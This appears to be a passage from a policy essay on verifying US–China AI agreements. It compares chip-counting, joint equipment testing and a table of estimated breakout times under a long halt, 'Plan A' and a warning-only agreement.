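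Daley also wants the two countries to test equipment together before they negotiate over it. Joint testing can come before political agreement. A group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Two decades is too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, with agreed assumptions about how a violator would cheat and results reported with their uncertainty. IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. It also proposes some of the facilities for testing, including shared test hardware and a data centre built from the start to be fully verifiable. The data centre seems especially useful because engineers from both countries could try to cheat there without seeing inside a working laboratory.

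The conflict is also much worse for some terms than for others. Counting chips reveals the size of a country's computing stock, which its rival can already partly estimate. Inspectors would have to test a model to judge whether it is below a capability ceiling, and read research to judge whether it is dangerous. A negotiator who doubts that filtered channels will work should prefer limits on chips, even where a capability limit would be closer to what both sides care about. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor foreign computing power, which also helps because a country does not have to ask its rival for information it can gather from outside.

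### How the three agreements do

The table shows how many months a leader or an equal would need to finish its takeoff under the halt and under Plan A, depending on how long the takeoff would have lasted at full speed without an agreement. These are upper limits, because the lead could become decisive before the takeoff finishes. The figures for the halt use Gan's equations and start when AI has just automated AI engineering. Those for Plan A use Davidson's estimates of the research speedup from stored chips, and assume that a tenth of the original time is unavoidable waiting for experiments.

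| Agreement | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt, chips frozen, at any date | 11.8 | 31.7 | 121 |
| Long halt, chips doubling every six months, after two years | 2.7 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| Plan A, breakout in 2033 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Plan A, breakout in 2040 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The earlier budget for detection and response was six months. With continuous reports, agreed triggers and a rehearsed restart, a government might manage two.

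The long halt easily meets the six-month budget if chips are frozen. Even in a nine-month takeoff it leaves almost six months to spare, or nearly four if the government needs only two months but the true breakout time is half the estimate. A halt signed before AI has automated AI engineering would leave more, because the violator would have to reach that point first. But the agreement Scher and colleagues wrote tracks new chips without capping them. There is a strong case for adding a cap, because if the stock kept doubling every six months, after two years the halt would fail the six-month budget in a fast takeoff and barely meet it in an 18-month one.

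A halt is weaker against hidden projects because it may have to last for decades. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two objections to a permanent pause. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is that someone secretly builds superintelligence, and it will almost certainly collapse at some point, perhaps in worse political conditions. Scher and colleagues accept that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Finke instead recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. That would give hidden projects less time, but developers who expected the limits to end could use the last years to prepare for a race.

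With a six-month budget, Plan A fails at all three takeoff speeds. With a two-month budget, it passes in a three-year takeoff and is marginal in an 18-month one. In a nine-month takeoff, restarting research would be too slow however well the government had prepared, so Plan A would depend on disabling the violator's chips within days. That might work, but the countries would be relying on the plan's least tested part when failure would be worst. Slower chip growth would help Plan A more than better inspection would, but it would give up some of the computing power the planners want for safety research.

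Under the warning-only agreement, the rival's only answer to a lawful, declared takeoff is to go faster. Suppose two countries have equal computing power, each uses half its chips for research, and one is six months behind. If the follower moves all its chips to research, it works about 1.4 times as fast under Gan's rule and catches up after about nine months. That is slightly too late in a nine-month takeoff, but soon enough in an 18-month one if the leader does not also move its own chips to research. The leader surely would. China has a fraction of American computing power, so it would gain even less from the warning.

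Daley's agreement therefore gives enough warning only if takeoff lasts several years, or if a six-month lead never becomes decisive. It could still be a sensible first step. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their halt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Under Daley's agreement, the two countries would already be counting chips and testing instruments together, tasks that take years to get right.
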